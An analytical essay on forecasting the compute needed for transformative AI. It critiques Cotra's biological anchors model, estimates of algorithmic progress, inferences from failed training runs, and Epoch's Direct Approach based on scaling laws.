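The figure depends somewhat on how Hernandez and Brown ran the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. Stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44x to 30x and lengthened the halving time by only about two months. They also made the networks' learning rate fall more smoothly during training, a minor change that often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four. If the final gain were four times smaller, the halving time would be more than 50% longer.

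The halving time for matching ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier, was 17 months, so a harder target in the same field made little difference. In machine translation, the compute needed fell much faster. It fell 61-fold in three years on one comparison and ninefold in one year on another, which means it halved every six and four months, respectively. Programs that played Go and Dota 2 improved faster still, but over a year or less and mostly through the work of one research group, so Hernandez and Brown treated them separately.

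They thought their method underestimated progress. It measures progress only after somebody has reached a level of performance, so it leaves out the ideas that first made that level reachable. They suggested such ideas might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100 or more. For instance, an earlier game-playing method might have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. This omission matters for TAI because nobody has built it, so all progress towards it so far is of the kind they could not measure.

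### How Cotra set her rate

Cotra said she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. Besides the image classifiers, she cited software for solving a standard set of 1,892 optimization problems, which had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown point out that the head of a company that sells such software designed the test. Cotra also knew of a 2013 review by Katja Grace of six areas of computing. She didn't examine it in detail, but someone familiar with it told her it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

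Cotra then chose slower rates than most of these figures suggested, for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Large groups of researchers could work directly on image classification because it had a simple benchmark. Nobody could measure progress on a transformative model that didn't exist, so its compute requirement would have to fall indirectly, through improvements on other tasks. A transformative model might also combine several abilities, such as vision, language and motor control, and halving its total compute might require progress on all of them. She said there was massive room for judgement in how far to adjust the rate, and expected some readers to prefer adjusting it the other way.

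She set a separate halving time for each hypothesis and limited how far algorithms could ever improve on those of 2020. The last two columns show how long it takes to reach each limit at a constant rate.

| Hypothesis | Halving time | Largest possible gain | Time to reach it at Cotra's rate | Time to reach it at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 23 years | 4 years |
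| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 20 years | 4 years |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 30 years | 6 years |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 20 years | 6 years |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 27 years | 8 years |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 33 years | 10 years |

Cotra generally assumes faster algorithmic progress and more room for it under the hypotheses that need the most compute, which makes sense if a method that uses more compute leaves more waste to remove. At the faster rate of 3x a year, algorithms would have reached her limit for the medium-horizon hypothesis in 2026, so anyone who adopts that rate instead of hers has to decide whether progress is about to stop or the limit was too low.

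### Was the adjustment reasonable?

Cotra had good reason to suspect that her evidence was biased towards fast progress. Researchers study tasks that they can measure, and these probably improve faster than others. Grace had warned that her figures were optimistic for this reason, and because people notice problems where progress is fast.

Cotra used 36 or 42 months for three of her hypotheses. Shrinking a noisy estimate towards a prior could not produce those values, because a weighted average always lies between the prior's centre and the estimate, and the classifiers gave 16 months, the optimization software gave 13, and the range from Grace's review ended at 36. Reaching 36 or 42 months requires a correction for bias, and a forecaster who can only guess at the bias should also widen their error range.

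Hernandez and Brown had argued for a correction in the opposite direction. They attributed most of the gain in image classification to techniques that would work on many tasks, such as better ways of connecting and normalizing a network's layers, though they acknowledged that these might help less with some kinds of reasoning. Translation, which is closer to what language models do, had improved much faster than image classification. Someone who weighed Cotra's reasons and theirs equally might have left the halving time at 16 months.

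The clearest mistake was to use a single halving time for each hypothesis. The figures for image classification, translation and optimization software (16, 17, 6, 4 and 13 months) have a standard deviation of nearly a factor of two, before allowing for the difference between these tasks and TAI. Suppose Cotra had kept 24 months as her central value for the medium-horizon hypothesis, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Later research on language models suggests a halving time of 8 months, which is 1.6 standard deviations below 24, so she would have given about a 6% chance to a value that short or shorter. Over ten years, a halving time of 24 months gives a total gain of 1.5 OOM, and one standard deviation either way changes that to 0.75 or 3 OOM.

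Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar criticism two years after her report. He thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for important inputs, and he expected faster algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten considers her low estimate of this progress the main reason her forecast predicted too late a date, and attributes the error to image classification being an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the large improvements.

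*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters' answers in the forecasting tournament implied a halving time of 1.6 years for image classification between 2024 and 2030. In late 2022, Epoch AI had estimated nine months from historical data. The superforecasters thus expected faster progress than Cotra did, but their figure was still closer to her 2 to 3.5 years than to Epoch's estimate. They were also forecasting progress on the narrow benchmark itself, so they had no reason to slow the rate as she did.

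### Estimating the rate from language models

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. They collected published results instead of retraining the models, and recorded each model's size, amount of training data, year and loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. They then fitted an equation that splits the fall in loss between larger models, more data and the passage of time, and treated the part due to time as algorithmic progress.

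Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simplifies the equation by assuming that only data limits performance:

ln *L* = constant − *β* ln *D* − *g* × year.

*L* is the loss and *D* is the amount of data. *β* measures how much the loss falls as the amount of data grows, and *g* is how much it falls each year when the amount of data stays the same. *g*/*β* is the yearly increase in log *D* that would have lowered the loss as much as the better algorithms did.

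The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. In reality some are ahead, and they can decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms. This makes *β* too high and *g* too low, so the estimated rate of progress is too low.

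The bias goes the other way if developers with better algorithms use less data, because data then looks less useful than it is and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill imagines a company that can beat its rival with a modest training run and so sees no need for a larger one. He proves that the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between data and the unobserved quality of algorithms, unless that correlation is too strongly negative.

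Whitfill simulated results using the dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues' data to test how large the error could be. When true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These figures depend heavily on how much he let algorithms vary between developers, so they show only that the bias could be serious.

Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping algorithms fixed give a *β* of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' value is about 0.04. In the simplified equation, doubling the data cuts the loss by 23% at 0.37 but by only 3% at 0.04. A given yearly improvement is therefore equivalent to about nine times as many doublings of data at the lower value, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the estimate might overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of nine.

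That would turn a halving time of eight months into one of six years, slower than any rate Cotra used. Selection seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Whitfill says the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. The possible bias is still a good reason to treat 3x a year as a rough estimate, even though it comes from a dataset with many more than six models.

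Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researchers decide how much compute to use with each algorithm. Hernandez and Brown's study comes closer to this, since they trained most of the networks themselves and stopped each one at the same accuracy. Their result is less subject to this bias, but it covers a task much less like TAI.

### Gains that grow with scale

In the inequality *C(y)* × *A(y)* ≥ *R*, algorithmic progress is a multiplier that depends only on the year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the largest improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language network, to transformers in 2017 and 2018. Another was the 2022 discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers had been making their models too large for the amount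 of training data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that draws on this research, illustrates the consequence with an invented example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, a method like Ho and colleagues' would still yield an estimate of a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years.

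For Cotra's model, this gain should not count as progress after 2020, because the transformer was already available then and OpenAI had used it for GPT-3. The 2020 requirement should already include the transformer's advantage at large scales. Chinchilla scaling came later and does count. A forecaster who applies the full 3x a year to Cotra's distribution may therefore be counting the transformer's benefit twice.

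It is hard to say how much remains. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, roughly doubled efficiency, and that five other changes together added less than a factor of 1.5. The post allows for improvements they didn't test and guesses that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. That limit works out to about 30% a year, which is close to Cotra's rates. However, the post disclaims expertise in training language models, and Gundlach and colleagues covered progress only up to mid-2023.

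The 30% figure also leaves out better training data, methods for handling longer texts, and the training that teaches models to reason at length. At least some of these would reduce the compute needed for TAI. The rate therefore depends on which improvements count as algorithmic. The post's example is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. The post's guessed breakdown of this reduction is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from more efficient use of the hardware and 8x from better data.

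On these guesses, the cost halved every nine months, but learning algorithms alone halved the compute needed only every three years. Learning algorithms and better data together gave a 40x gain, or a halving every 16 months. This 16-month figure is the most relevant of the three to the compute requirement, because making fuller use of a chip saves money without reducing the number of FLOP a model needs. It matches Hernandez and Brown's estimate only by coincidence.

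Gains in hardware efficiency can also be counted twice. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that progress was worth about 4x a year, including ways of running models more efficiently on the hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, and they run at 40% of their rated speed instead of 60% because they spend longer waiting for data from each other. Its engineers then restore the 60%. A forecaster whose estimate of *C(y)* already assumes 60% would count this gain twice by also multiplying *A(y)* by 1.5.

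### Catching up with the frontier

Two estimates from late 2025 are much higher. In December, Ho and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x, using benchmark scores instead of loss. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16x to 60x a year for what it calls catch-up progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached.

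Benchmark scores can improve faster than loss because better data and later stages of training may help a model answer questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. In one respect this makes the scores a more useful guide to TAI than loss, since an economic transformation depends on what models can do. But developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks, the kind of narrow optimization that worried Cotra.

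The range from 1x to 50x is so wide that it should barely change a forecaster's estimate. If the forecaster starts at 3x a year with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM and treats the range as a 95% interval, the new evidence has a standard deviation of about 0.43 OOM. The weighting rule gives that evidence a weight of 0.18 and raises the forecaster's estimate only to 3.4x. The update should be smaller still if the studies share errors, and Whitfill thinks selection bias affects almost all estimates based on published models.

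The catch-up figures describe matching an existing model. A company can do this by training a smaller model on the existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The developers of the first transformative system would have no such model to copy, so distillation would help them much less. Distillation may also explain why the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3x a year after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, as Gundlach and colleagues found in another paper. Newer models can also use more compute on each answer, so less training compute doesn't always mean less compute overall.

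The catch-up rates also couldn't have applied throughout the period since 2020. At 16x a year for six years, the compute needed to match GPT-3 would have fallen from about 3e23 FLOP to 2e16, or 18 seconds on a processor running at 1e15 FLOP/s. At 60x a year, it would take about six milliseconds. Training nanochat, which only matches the much weaker GPT-2, took three hours on eight processors. The catch-up rates may describe how quickly smaller models have recently caught up with the frontier, but we can't use them to convert today's runs into 2020 units.

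| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Total gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adopted rates | A transformative model | 1.2x to 1.4x | 0.5 to 0.9 OOM |
| Learning algorithms other than transformers and Chinchilla scaling, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Language-model performance | about 1.3x | 0.7 OOM |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7x | 1.4 OOM |
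| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text | about 3x | 2.9 OOM |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | about 6x (1x to 50x) | 4.7 OOM (0 to 10) |
| MIRI's Technical Governance Team | A capability already reached by another model | 16x to 60x | 7 to 11 OOM |

For Cotra's model, the rate should include better data and training methods introduced since 2020, and exclude distillation, hardware use and the transformer's growing advantage. None of these studies measures exactly this rate. A range from 1.3x to 6x a year seems reasonable. The lower end is based on learning algorithms alone, and the upper end on the central benchmark estimate. The range's geometric mean is 2.8x, close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 result.

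If that range covers two standard deviations on either side, the gain over six years is about 2.7 OOM, with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. An independent error of that size hardly matters when a forecaster compares a recent run with a prior whose standard deviation is 4 OOM, because the combined standard deviation is only 4.1 OOM. It matters much more for forecasting dates. If the same rate continues for another ten years, the standard deviation of the total gain since 2020 grows to about 2.7 OOM. That equals almost four years of growth in physical compute at the recent rate, or about ten years at the rate Cotra assumed after 2025.

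## What past training runs rule out

If a training run that didn't produce TAI were perfect evidence that TAI needs more compute than the run used, a forecaster would truncate the distribution, deleting all the probability at or below the amount the run used and scaling up the rest so that it sums to one.

### How Cotra truncated her distributions

Cotra truncated each of her hypotheses before combining them. The largest training run of 2019 was AlphaStar's, at about 1e23 FLOP, and she set the probability of anything lower to zero. She assumed there was no evidence against values of 1e27 FLOP or more, so she left their probabilities unchanged. Between these levels she interpolated on the logarithmic scale, keeping 25% of the original probability at 1e24, 50% at 1e25 and 75% at 1e26. She then rescaled each distribution to sum to one.

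This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. The lifetime figure is close to the 32% that a normal distribution centred on 1e27 with a standard deviation of 4 OOM would lose. Half of that 32% comes from values below 1e23 and half from the partial discount applied to values above that.

A hypothesis that put 30% of its probability on outcomes that didn't happen should also lose 30% of its weight relative to a hypothesis that lost nothing. Cotra took this into account when she chose her weights, although she described the update against the lifetime hypothesis as almost a factor of two, which is more than a 30% loss implies. Undoing the losses of 30% and 10% turns her final weights of 5% and 20% back into about 7% and 21%. Anyone who takes her published medians and weights and truncates at 1e27 again will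 count the same failures twice.

### The market-efficiency argument

When Cotra wrote in July 2020, nobody had trained a model with anything close to 1e27 FLOP, so there were no failed runs in most of the range she discounted. She relied there on an argument about markets. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid far more. If a somewhat larger run could have produced a transformative model, she expected that some company would already have trained one, or at least have trained models with a massive economic impact. This is a version of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that large, foreseeable profits don't stay unclaimed for long.

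If 1e23 FLOP cost $1 million, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion. Cotra's interpolation therefore amounts to a 75% chance that somebody would have found and paid for a transformative run costing $10 million, a 50% chance at $100 million, and a 25% chance at $1 billion.

She made a related argument from continuity, that technologies rarely skip intermediate levels of economic impact. Under the lifetime hypothesis, the yearly value added by machine learning could have jumped from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world growth from about 3% to 30%, without passing through the levels in between.

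The premise about markets looks weaker now than it did in 2020. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, took about 2.6e24 FLOP, which would have cost $26 million at Cotra's price. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president put ChatGPT's users at about a billion in 2026. Several companies could have afforded such a run in 2020, but none did one. Cotra assumed that companies would spend more if they had reason to expect a substantial profit, but they couldn't have had much reason until somebody tried. GPT-3.5 benefited from training methods that developers worked out after 2020, so the opportunity wasn't fully available in 2020. Still, a 75% chance that somebody would have found a transformative run at $10 million seems too high.

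Her results don't depend much on this. If the market argument were only half as strong between 1e23 and 1e27, the normal distribution above would lose 24% instead of 32%, and the lifetime hypothesis has a small weight anyway.

Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing and have carried out most of the training runs that Cotra could only argue about. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Up to that level, forecasters can look at what the models did instead of asking why nobody had built them.

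Above that level, the market argument still applies to runs that somebody could have bought but didn't. This range has shrunk from about four OOMs above the largest existing run in 2020 to perhaps one. In 2020, $10 billion was 10,000 times the cost of AlphaStar. GPT-6 Astra cost $500 million to $1 billion to train, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, so its funds would have covered a run at most a few hundred times as expensive. But it couldn't have found enough chips for a run that large. Astra used 100,000 processors, and Infobae reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects the next run to use 400,000, which is only 0.6 OOM more over the same number of days. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 20 million AI chips worldwide. Even if OpenAI had used all of them, it would have had only 200 times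 as many as it used for Astra.

The spending is also a poor measure of how many companies think a transformative run is within reach. Big Technology reports that much of OpenAI's $122 billion is for infrastructure to serve users.

Cotra also counted investors' caution as evidence against the lifetime hypothesis, because if it were right, she would have expected them to value AI much more highly than they did in 2020. Investors have since become far more enthusiastic, so this evidence against a low compute requirement has mostly gone, but their enthusiasm isn't equally strong evidence for one. Satariano and colleagues report worries among economists and investors that technology companies are spending faster than they can profit, and note that recessions and a stock market crash punctuated the railway, electrification and dot-com booms. If investors can be that overoptimistic, they could also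 have been too cautious in 2020.

### Converting a later run into 2020 units

Cotra's distribution covers the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, so the cut-off based on Grok 4 must be its effective compute, which is 5e26 FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gain from five years of algorithmic progress.

The table shows the result for three rates within the range that the studies of algorithmic progress support. The figures in the last two columns aren't Cotra's; they come from a simplified copy of her mixture, made for illustration. In this copy, each hypothesis is a normal distribution with her published median and weight and a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and the 10% she gave to "none of these" lies above every cut-off. The copy's median before truncation is about 1e35 FLOP.

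| Algorithmic progress per year | Gain over five years | The 5e26 run in 2020 units | Probability removed | Median of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 3.7x | 2e27 | 5% | 2e35 |
| 3x | 243x | 1.2e29 | 10% | 5e35 |
| 6x | 7,800x | 4e30 | 18% | 2e36 |

If algorithms improve 1.3x a year, close to the rates Cotra assumed, about four of the five percentage points lie below 1e27, where she had already discounted the probability. At that rate, she would have learned almost nothing about the requirement from five more years of larger training runs. If algorithms improve 3x a year, about six of the ten points lie above 1e27 and so are new.

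These percentages depend on how wide each hypothesis is. At the 3x rate, 7% of the probability would fall below the cut-off with a standard deviation of 2 OOM, and 14% with one of 4 OOM. Uncertainty about the rate changes the average less. A forecaster who thinks the three rates are equally likely should remove about 11% of the probability, nearly the same as at 3x.

Most of the lost weight comes from the hypotheses that need the least compute. At 3x, the weight on the lifetime hypothesis drops from 5% to 2%, and the weight on short horizons drops from 20% to 16%. The weight on "none of these" rises from 10% to 11%, and it will keep rising as long as larger runs fail to produce transformative AI.

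Using GPT-6 Astra would move the cut-off further. Its training compute of just under 1e27 FLOP, with six years of progress at 3x a year, comes to about 7e29 in 2020 units, which would exclude 14%. But that compute figure is an outside estimate, and other recent models have the same problem. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. A model can set such a record without anyone outside the company knowing how much compute it took, and without that figure it can't provide a cut-off. The largest known run may therefore be smaller than the largest one developers have already tried.

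### Why faster progress raises the estimated requirement

In the last column of the table, the median rises from 2e35 FLOP if algorithms improve 1.3x a year to 2e36 if they improve 6x a year, because the same failed run equals more compute in 2020 units when algorithms have improved faster. Faster algorithmic progress therefore seems to put TAI further away.

Measured with 2025 algorithms instead, the requirement falls as the assumed rate of algorithmic progress rises. Dividing each median by the gain since 2020 gives about 6e34 FLOP at 1.3x a year, 2e33 at 3x and 2e32 at 6x. These figures are 8.1, 6.6 and 5.7 OOM above Grok 4's training compute. Faster progress also closes the remaining gap sooner. If physical compute kept growing by 5x a year, which may be optimistic, and algorithms kept improving at the assumed rates, closing the gap would take about ten, six and four years respectively.

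So a forecaster who learns that algorithms have improved faster than they thought should still expect TAI sooner, but not by as much as if they raised the rate and left the truncation where it was. With the 3x rate and the old truncation, the median date in this copy would be about seven months too early. That error is small, but the model would also imply a 10% chance that a transformative run was already feasible in 2025, which most forecasters would want to remove.

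The lack of TAI is also weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of one third on each of the three rates. Failure to reach TAI was a little more likely if progress was slow, because past training runs would then have used less effective compute. Updating on that failure gives 36% for 1.3x, 34% for 3x and 31% for 6x. Direct studies of algorithms are nearly always stronger evidence about the rate.

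### Three priors under the same cut-off

The next table shows how much a failed run reduces disagreement between people with different priors. It applies the cut-off of 1.2e29 FLOP to a log-uniform prior from 1e23 to 1e41, a normal prior centred on 1e33 with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, and the simplified copy of Cotra's mixture. For each prior, it gives the chance that the requirement lies within the next three OOM, between 1.2e29 and 1.2e32 FLOP. With compute growing by 5x a year and algorithms improving by 3x, developers would cover that range in about two and a half years.

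| Prior | Probability below the cut-off | Next three OOM, before truncation | Next three OOM, after truncation | After, if a sufficient run had a 50% chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1e23 to 1e41 | 34% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| Normal, 33 ± 4 | 16% | 25% | 29% | 27% |
| Simplified mixture | 10% | 17% | 19% | 18% |

The log-uniform prior and the mixture initially gave these three OOM the same probability, 17%. They differ after truncation only because the log-uniform prior had much more of its probability below the cut-off. Truncation raises the log-uniform prior's figure to 17/66, or 25%, and the mixture's to 17/90, or 19%. Someone who put a third of their probability on values that have since failed should be more surprised by the failures than someone who put a tenth there, and has more probability to redistribute.

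The normal prior gives the highest figure for a different reason. The three OOM lie just below its centre, where it is densest, and its upper tail is thin. Before truncation, only 11% of it lay above 1e38 FLOP, compared with 30% of the mixture, which includes separate hypotheses for long horizons and evolution and puts 10% on "none of these".

That 10% accounts for part of the gap. If the other two priors also put 10% on values beyond their range, the log-uniform figure would fall from 25% to 22% and the normal one from 29% to 26%. The failed runs so far provide no evidence about how large that share should be.

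As with Davidson's log-uniform prior, the result depends heavily on the upper end of the range. If the upper end were 1e35 instead of 1e41, the chance for the next three orders of magnitude would be about 51%.

I find the agreement between the three priors more striking than the difference, given that one comes from biology, one is a round-number guess and one is meant to reflect almost no knowledge. The failed runs didn't produce this agreement, because the three figures were already about as close before truncation (17% to 25%) as they were afterwards (19% to 29%).

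### How a failed run can mislead

Truncation assumes that a large enough run would have produced TAI and that people would have noticed. If a large enough run had a 50% chance of going unnoticed or using the wrong method, the forecaster should halve the probability below the cut-off instead of setting it to zero. This hardly changes the mixture (last column of the table). It matters more for the log-uniform prior, which would still give a 20% chance that compute on the scale of Grok 4's run is already enough.

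The compute requirement is the compute needed by the most efficient method available, so there is a serious possibility that past runs failed because they used the wrong methods. One failed run shows only that one method failed. AlphaStar's failure to transform the economy is no evidence about what 1e23 FLOP could have done on a task other than StarCraft. Cotra's zero probability below 1e23 FLOP therefore also relies on her market argument, which is strongest in that range because so many people could afford the runs.

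Recent history gives an example of how much a better method can add. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. Anyone who decided in 2023 that GPT-4 had shown what a base model of that quality could do would have been badly wrong. (OpenAI admits that it measured this on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact.)

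Converting to 2020 units adjusts for algorithmic progress, but this covers only some improvements in methods. Cotra's definition gives the experts of 2020 a few years to experiment, so the 2020 requirement should already reflect any method they could have found in that time. If reasoning training is such a method, the early failures at GPT-4's scale ruled out less than they seemed to.

The evidence about a given level of compute gets stronger as more people try different things there. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that the largest data center of late 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and expects one site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Suppose that GPT-4's level of compute is enough for transformative AI, but that each attempt has only a 1% chance of using the right method. Twenty attempts would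 then have an 18% chance of finding it, and 240 attempts, or a year's worth, would have a 91% chance. In practice, developers use most of their computing for other things, and their attempts are too similar to count as independent. Even so, GPT-4's scale is much better explored than Grok 4's, where there have been only a few runs.

Delays in economic effects weaken the evidence from recent runs in particular. Even a transformative model would raise economic growth only once companies had put it to use. Suppose this takes five years on average, with the same chance of the effect appearing at any moment. If GPT-4 were transformative, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing no effect on growth about three and a half years after its release. For Grok 4, after about fifteen months, the chance would be 78%.

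With these numbers, the two models together reduce the probability below 1.2e29 FLOP in the simplified mixture from 10% to about 7%. GPT-4 accounts for a good part of this reduction, although its training run comes to only about 6e26 FLOP in 2020 units at 3x a year, two OOM below Grok 4's. A gradual cut-off like Cotra's would fit better than a sharp one, because it would remove most of the probability at levels that many developers reached years ago and very little at the level of the latest run.

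If a model could do most of the work in the economy, though, forecasters could probably tell from its developer's revenue and the tasks it completed long before they could tell from GDP. A forecaster who uses those measures instead can assume a shorter delay, but then has to specify which results would count as TAI.

People already disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Huang called it AGI, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had also said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was much more guarded, saying that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour". If the target were AGI as Huang uses the term, Astra would be a success, and its compute would be an upper bound on the requirement instead of a lower one. In the simplified mixture, a failure at 7e29 FLOP removes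 the 14% of the probability below that level, and a success removes the 86% above it. A forecaster with a looser threshold than Cotra's has to decide what counts as success before using the run as evidence.

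## Evidence from scaling laws and measured capabilities

Failed training runs show that the requirement is probably higher than the compute they used, but not how much higher. Forecasters have tried to use the performance of existing models to estimate how much more compute would be enough. Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from how well models predict text. Other forecasters extrapolate the length of tasks that models can complete.

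### How the Direct Approach works

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work, such as a scientific paper, from a person's, the model is at least as good as the person at producing it. A model can also match people without imitating them, just as a program can play Go extremely well without playing like a person. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match them.

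The calculation begins with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word, and the loss is the model's average surprise at each token. A team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the equation

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest, *L* − *E*, is the gap between the model's text and human text. If developers divide their compute *C* between parameters and data in the best way, the equation simplifies, as Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, shows, to

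*L* − *E* = 1070/*C*^0.154.

For GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP, the gap is about 0.14. The unit is the nat, which measures information in natural logarithms.

Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, starts at even odds between human and machine, and stops when 90% sure. An ideal judge knows exactly how probable each token is under both hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule, so each token moves the log odds towards the truth by the size of the gap, on average. Being 90% sure means odds of 9 to 1, which is 2.2 nats from even odds. The judge stops on the wrong side a tenth of the time, so the average net movement is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. GPT-4's gap is 0.14 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about 1.76/0.14, or 13 tokens, to identify it.

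Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu divide each update by a slowdown factor, *s*, so that a person needs *s* times as many tokens. The number of tokens a person needs is called the model's k-performance:

*k* = 1.76 × *s*/(*L* − *E*).

Substituting the formula for the gap and solving for compute gives approximately

*C* = (610 × *k*/*s*)^6.5.

A forecaster then chooses the *k* at which a model would be transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu focused on scientific papers because automating science seemed the likeliest way for software alone to transform the economy. Epoch AI uses these default inputs in its interactive model:

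| Input | Median | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*, tokens needed to identify a transformative model | 21,000 | 2,000 to 222,000 (80% interval) | Internal poll, with the length of a scientific paper as a guide |
| *s*, human slowdown | 53 | 10 to 290 (70% interval) | Internal poll |
| *α* and *β* | 0.34 and 0.28 | Standard deviation of 0.05 each | DeepMind's fit |

At the medians, *C* is 1e35 FLOP.

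### How firm is the bound?

Because of the exponent of 6.5, changing either of the two polled inputs by a factor of ten moves the bound by 6.5 OOM. The ranges of these inputs alone give the bound a standard deviation of about 7 OOM, and the uncertainty in *α* and *β* raises this to about 8 OOM.

| Change to the default inputs | Bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1e35 |
| *k* of 5,600 tokens, the average length of one paper | 2e31 |
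| *k* ten times higher | 3e41 |
| *s* of 10 | 5e39 |
| Corrected scaling law | about 2e32 |

The slowdown of 10 comes from Liu, who estimated it from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a machine. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which works out to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge would have got 0.14 from GPT-4, so the slowdown was between 5 and 14. This figure is rough because the game used several models and the calculation assumes that DeepMind's equation describes GPT-4. But it is the only one here based on human behaviour, and it is well below the poll's median. Trained experts with unlimited time would presumably do better than these players, which would raise the bound further.

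Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a more careful experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and accuracy. Liu doubts that anyone could calculate the ideal judge's performance for comparison, because that requires the exact probability that a person would write a given phrase. He suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, because the models' probabilities are known.

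In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph, found that DeepMind's scaling law didn't fit the data, and corrected it. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reran an early version of the Direct Approach with the new values. The median compute requirement fell from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median date for TAI moved from 2054 to 2044.

At 1e35 FLOP, the gap would be about 0.004 nats. The corrected fit gives *E* as 1.82, and its standard error of 0.03 is several times larger than the gap. Even if the equation is correct, the bound therefore depends on the curve keeping its shape many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

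Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, found the approach elegant but disliked the slowdown factor. He argued that judges who knew they updated too slowly could update faster, and thought it more likely that people sometimes update in the wrong direction. He also worried about models that are nearly perfect but occasionally make an obvious mistake, as image generators did with hands. Such a model could have a small average gap, yet a judge could still identify it immediately. Occasional mistakes also matter for competence, since one false step can invalidate a proof in an otherwise convincing paper.

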